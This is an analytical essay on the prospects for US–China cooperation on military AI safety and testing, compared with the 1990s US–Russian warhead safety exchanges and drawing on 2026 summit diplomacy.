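A shared standard could either restrict the use of military AI or encourage it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that many AI systems would count as too unsafe for military use under long-established principles of safety engineering, and that the AI race is weakening those principles. Two rivals that agreed on a strict limit for false alarms and kept to it might have to leave some weapons in storage, while a limit that their existing drones could already meet would give them an excuse to use those drones more.

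## Which conditions of the 1990s are missing between military AI rivals today?

The United States and China partly meet two of the conditions that helped the warhead exchanges: their leaders support talks, and both governments regard AI as dangerous. The other conditions are weaker or absent. The United States told the Soviet Union about coded locks in the early 1960s, when almost none of these conditions existed, so some of the gaps matter less than they seem.

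| Condition | United States and Russia, 1990s | United States and China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized danger | Warhead accidents and theft | A general worry about losing control of AI |
| Economic distress | Severe in Russia | Some economic trouble in China, but no need for American aid |
| Parity and settled designs | Comparable experience with aging warheads | Close competition over systems that change constantly |
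| Laboratories and secrecy rules | Six state laboratories and long-established rules | Many private developers and unsettled rules |
| Joint experiments | Nuclear test measurements in 1988 | Civilian research, but no known joint work on weapons |
| Support from the top | Presidential agreements and written criteria | Frequent summits, with few details |
| Money | Mostly American | Each side could pay its own way |

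### A danger both sides recognize

American and Russian engineers could name the accidents they feared, such as a truck fire that scattered plutonium, but American and Chinese leaders have so far described the danger of AI much more broadly. At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that talks on AI were meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

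But Bessent also treated Chinese AI itself as a threat. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called an American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. The United States and China cannot work together against that danger as Americans and Russians did against fires.

The harm from an accident also falls on different people. A warhead that went off in a Russian rail yard would have killed Russians, so Russia had a strong reason to prevent it. A drone that mistakes a bus for a military truck will probably kill civilians in the country it is attacking. The nearest AI equivalent to the old danger is a mistake that could start a war neither government wants, such as a drone firing on the other country's ship. The American and Chinese presidents recognized one danger of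 this kind in November 2024, when they agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Bucknall and colleagues recount.

### Economic distress and money

Russian weapons scientists went months without pay in the 1990s, and even small American contracts helped their institutes. China is not in that position. The Washington think tank CSIS wrote in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing faced economic challenges at home and hoped to prevent new American tariffs and export controls. Those pressures give China a reason to keep relations calm, but not to ask for help with weapons safety.

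If China asked for something in return for cooperation, it might well be advanced chips. The US Commerce Department tightened its limits on these chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including limits on overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. American officials could object that the chips train both civilian and military AI, much as they objected to fast computers for Russian weapons laboratories. Bessent said that China had ordered few Nvidia H200s, the best chips it could still buy, because it was trying to build its own.

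The lack of American money would have advantages. Paying for most of the work in Russia gave the Americans more say over it, which many Russians resented. The US–China laboratory program of the 1990s ran without American payments, and today each country could easily afford to send its own specialists to a workshop. But Russian institutes that needed contracts had a reason to press cautious officials for permission, and Chinese institutes would need a different one.

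### Old warheads and new software

American and Russian weapons scientists met as equals and by the 1990s were mainly comparing their experience with old designs, whereas American and Chinese AI developers are competing over new ones. When the technology is moving quickly, even a small hint may be valuable to a rival that is close behind.

Approvals that took as long as those of the 1990s would also be too slow for military AI. The Russians asked to discuss dismantlement in December 1992, and WSSX entered into force 30 months later. If a military retrained its drone software every six months, an answer that took 30 months would arrive five versions late. General methods stay useful longer, because engineers calculate how many test pictures they need in the same way for every version. Rapid change is therefore another reason to share methods instead of details about particular systems.

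It could also shorten the time that some secrets stay sensitive. Warhead designs remain sensitive for decades, but a military might be willing to describe the failures of a drone model that it retired two years ago. The military would first have to check that the newer model did not share those faults, as it could well do if engineers trained both on the same pictures.

### Private developers and unsettled secrecy

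The six principal laboratories in WSSX were all state-owned, but much of the AI that militaries use begins in private companies, which have commercial secrets to protect from competitors at home and abroad. A committee of government departments could approve a discussion of test methods, but to share a company's own methods it would need the company's consent or a contract that already gave the government the right to share them.

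American law had treated warhead design as secret since 1946, so by the 1990s engineers had decades of practice recognizing what they could not discuss. AI has no comparable tradition. Governments classify particular weapons and spy images, but the same technique for finding a model's mistakes may appear in a university paper, a commercial product and a weapons program.

Existing rules give engineers limited help. Bucknall and colleagues describe guidelines that tell academics to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and to look up export controls on items such as encryption software. They found that few of these guidelines address the risks of a specific technology, and that the procedures governments use when they cooperate with a rival are opaque. It is therefore easier for a researcher to find out whether a Chinese university is under sanctions than whether a test plan reveals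 too much.

Mistakes are more harmful when sharing software, because anyone who receives a leaked program has a working copy. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a memo in which Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. An official who believes this will be reluctant to send China even a program that only monitors a drone.

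### Joint experience and public research

American and Chinese weapons engineers have no equivalent of the joint US–Soviet nuclear test measurements of 1988. This would matter a great deal if Ding is right that complex sharing requires earlier technical cooperation. But civilian researchers in the two countries collaborate more than those of any other pair, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In 2017 China passed Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety, though Americans still wrote most of their papers without foreign partners.

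Companies have worked across the border too. Microsoft opened a research institute in China in 1998, and in 2015 its team introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much larger image-recognition models. Supporters of cooperation can point to the benefit for researchers everywhere, though a skeptic can respond that better image recognition also helps drones find targets.

Much of the research on testing AI is public, including the Pentagon's guidebooks, and so are some of the models. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) describes Beijing as courting other countries with open-source AI. American researchers can download such models and look for faults without anyone's permission, which they could never have done with a Russian warhead. But they cannot examine a military version trained on secret images. Co-authors at two universities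 also don't gain the experience that weapons engineers gained in the 1990s, when they had to judge in conversation how much they could say.

Russia's weapons laboratories have a long record of work with the Americans and the habits of secrecy that go with it. But the two governments have ended nearly all of that cooperation, and the memories of the people who took part are now about thirty years old.

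### Support from the top

The American and Chinese governments began discussing AI only recently. Bucknall and colleagues note that the two presidents first discussed it at a meeting in 2023, and that officials held a separate dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. The talks resumed in September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that they took place alongside trade consultations.

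Just before the visit ended, the leaders had reached no formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The US and Chinese governments then published parallel statements, each announcing a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry also said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

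On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the closest the 2026 diplomacy has come to exchanging assurance methods. But "release" suggests commercial models, and Bessent did not mention testing weapons.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the leaders had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) used a slightly different phrase, and neither version gave details. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but the written accounts of the talks do not include this.

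| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What neither explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet again "by November" | "AI Dialogue", to meet again "in November" | Whether it covers weapons |
| Incident channel, September | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Which incidents count |
| Guardrails, November | Trump mentioned them | Not in the written account | What they would be |
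| Military decisions, November | Bessent described an agreement on television | Xi spoke only of human control of AI in general | How a human must be involved |

The Chinese account of Shenzhen does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel either. It reports that Xi called for human control, but it describes only an action plan for the whole relationship as agreed. Two days before the meeting, the public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

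These details would determine what the understanding prevents. Bessent said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An officer who approves every target would satisfy this, but so would a general who orders an attack and then lets a thousand drones choose their own targets. A single drone strike might not count as a major operation.

Trump's support has also been uneven. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Rejecting regulation need not rule out technical talks between two countries, since WSSX did not regulate warheads either. But in 1995 the White House gave agencies written criteria and a 30-day deadline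 for reviewing proposals, and engineers would need something similar now.

### McDonnell's three cases

McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organization CNA, examined three attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce nuclear risks:

- In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air. The Soviet Union rejected the idea two weeks later.
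- In 1958 the two countries stopped nuclear tests while they negotiated a ban. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing. Doubts about verification, domestic pressure and the wish to score points in public had all weakened the talks.
- Between 1964 and 1966 the two countries settled how far NATO members could share nuclear weapons. They preserved existing arrangements and denied West Germany its own arsenal, which opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

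McDonnell concluded that cooperation is more likely to start and last when neither side worries about the other gaining more, when leaders think far ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. He gave nuclear safety and security agreements as examples of cooperation that favors neither side.

Military AI does poorly on the first two points. Better testing can produce a better weapon, so each side has reason to worry about the other's gains. Leaders are also working to short deadlines. In September, Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months. Cheating is easy to hide in software, but that matters more for a treaty limiting weapons than for an exchange of methods. WSSX worked without inspections because the two governments limited what they shared.

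The study is a limited guide to AI because its three cases are too few to show which factors mattered most, all date from the early Cold War, and none was an exchange between engineers. McDonnell wrote that his recommendations might be useful beyond nuclear risks, but he did not test this.

His practical advice does apply to the 2026 talks. He recommended involving few countries, defining important terms, negotiating in private and keeping the subject separate from other disputes. Washington and Beijing have kept the talks between themselves, but they have discussed AI at summits that also dealt with tariffs and Taiwan. Bessent also announced the military understanding on television, though he insisted that competition over AI would not affect the understanding.

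### What the two countries could build

A glossary would be the easiest place to start, and one is clearly needed already. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement still called it AI. Agreeing on the word "incident" matters more. If China reported every drone that left its permitted area and the United States reported only accidents that killed someone, each would misunderstand what it meant when the other reported nothing.

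Officials could work out such differences by practicing with invented incidents. Each side would receive the same story, for example about a drone that loses its radio link and turns toward a foreign ship. Each would decide separately whether to send an alert and fill in a form, and then the two would compare results. Nobody would have to describe a real drone. The exercises would also give them the regular contact that Kelly and colleagues want the two governments to establish before a crisis.

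A first joint experiment could be almost as harmless. American and Chinese engineers could test the same published image-recognition model on the same 10,000 ordinary pictures of civilian vehicles. If the Americans counted 40 false alarms and the Chinese counted 65, the difference would probably come from the procedure, such as how confident the model had to be before the engineers counted its answer. Each team would learn how the other tests software without learning how well the other country's weapons work. The 1988 experiment similarly let the two sides compare ways of measuring one explosion.

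The two governments could also adapt the WSSX rule for marking and protecting sensitive papers. An AI version would also have to ban training models on the material and require consent from any company whose work the material describes. Neither side could check that the other obeyed the ban, so the rule would suit written procedures and test summaries much better than programs or collections of pictures.

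Negotiators cannot restore other conditions of the 1990s. They cannot slow AI development to the pace of warhead design, turn competing companies into a few state laboratories, or recover a program once someone has copied it. Chernobyl had also persuaded Russian engineers of the danger before the Americans arrived. Without a comparable accident, American and Chinese engineers would have to persuade their governments with test results and near misses, and the most convincing of those are likely to be secret.
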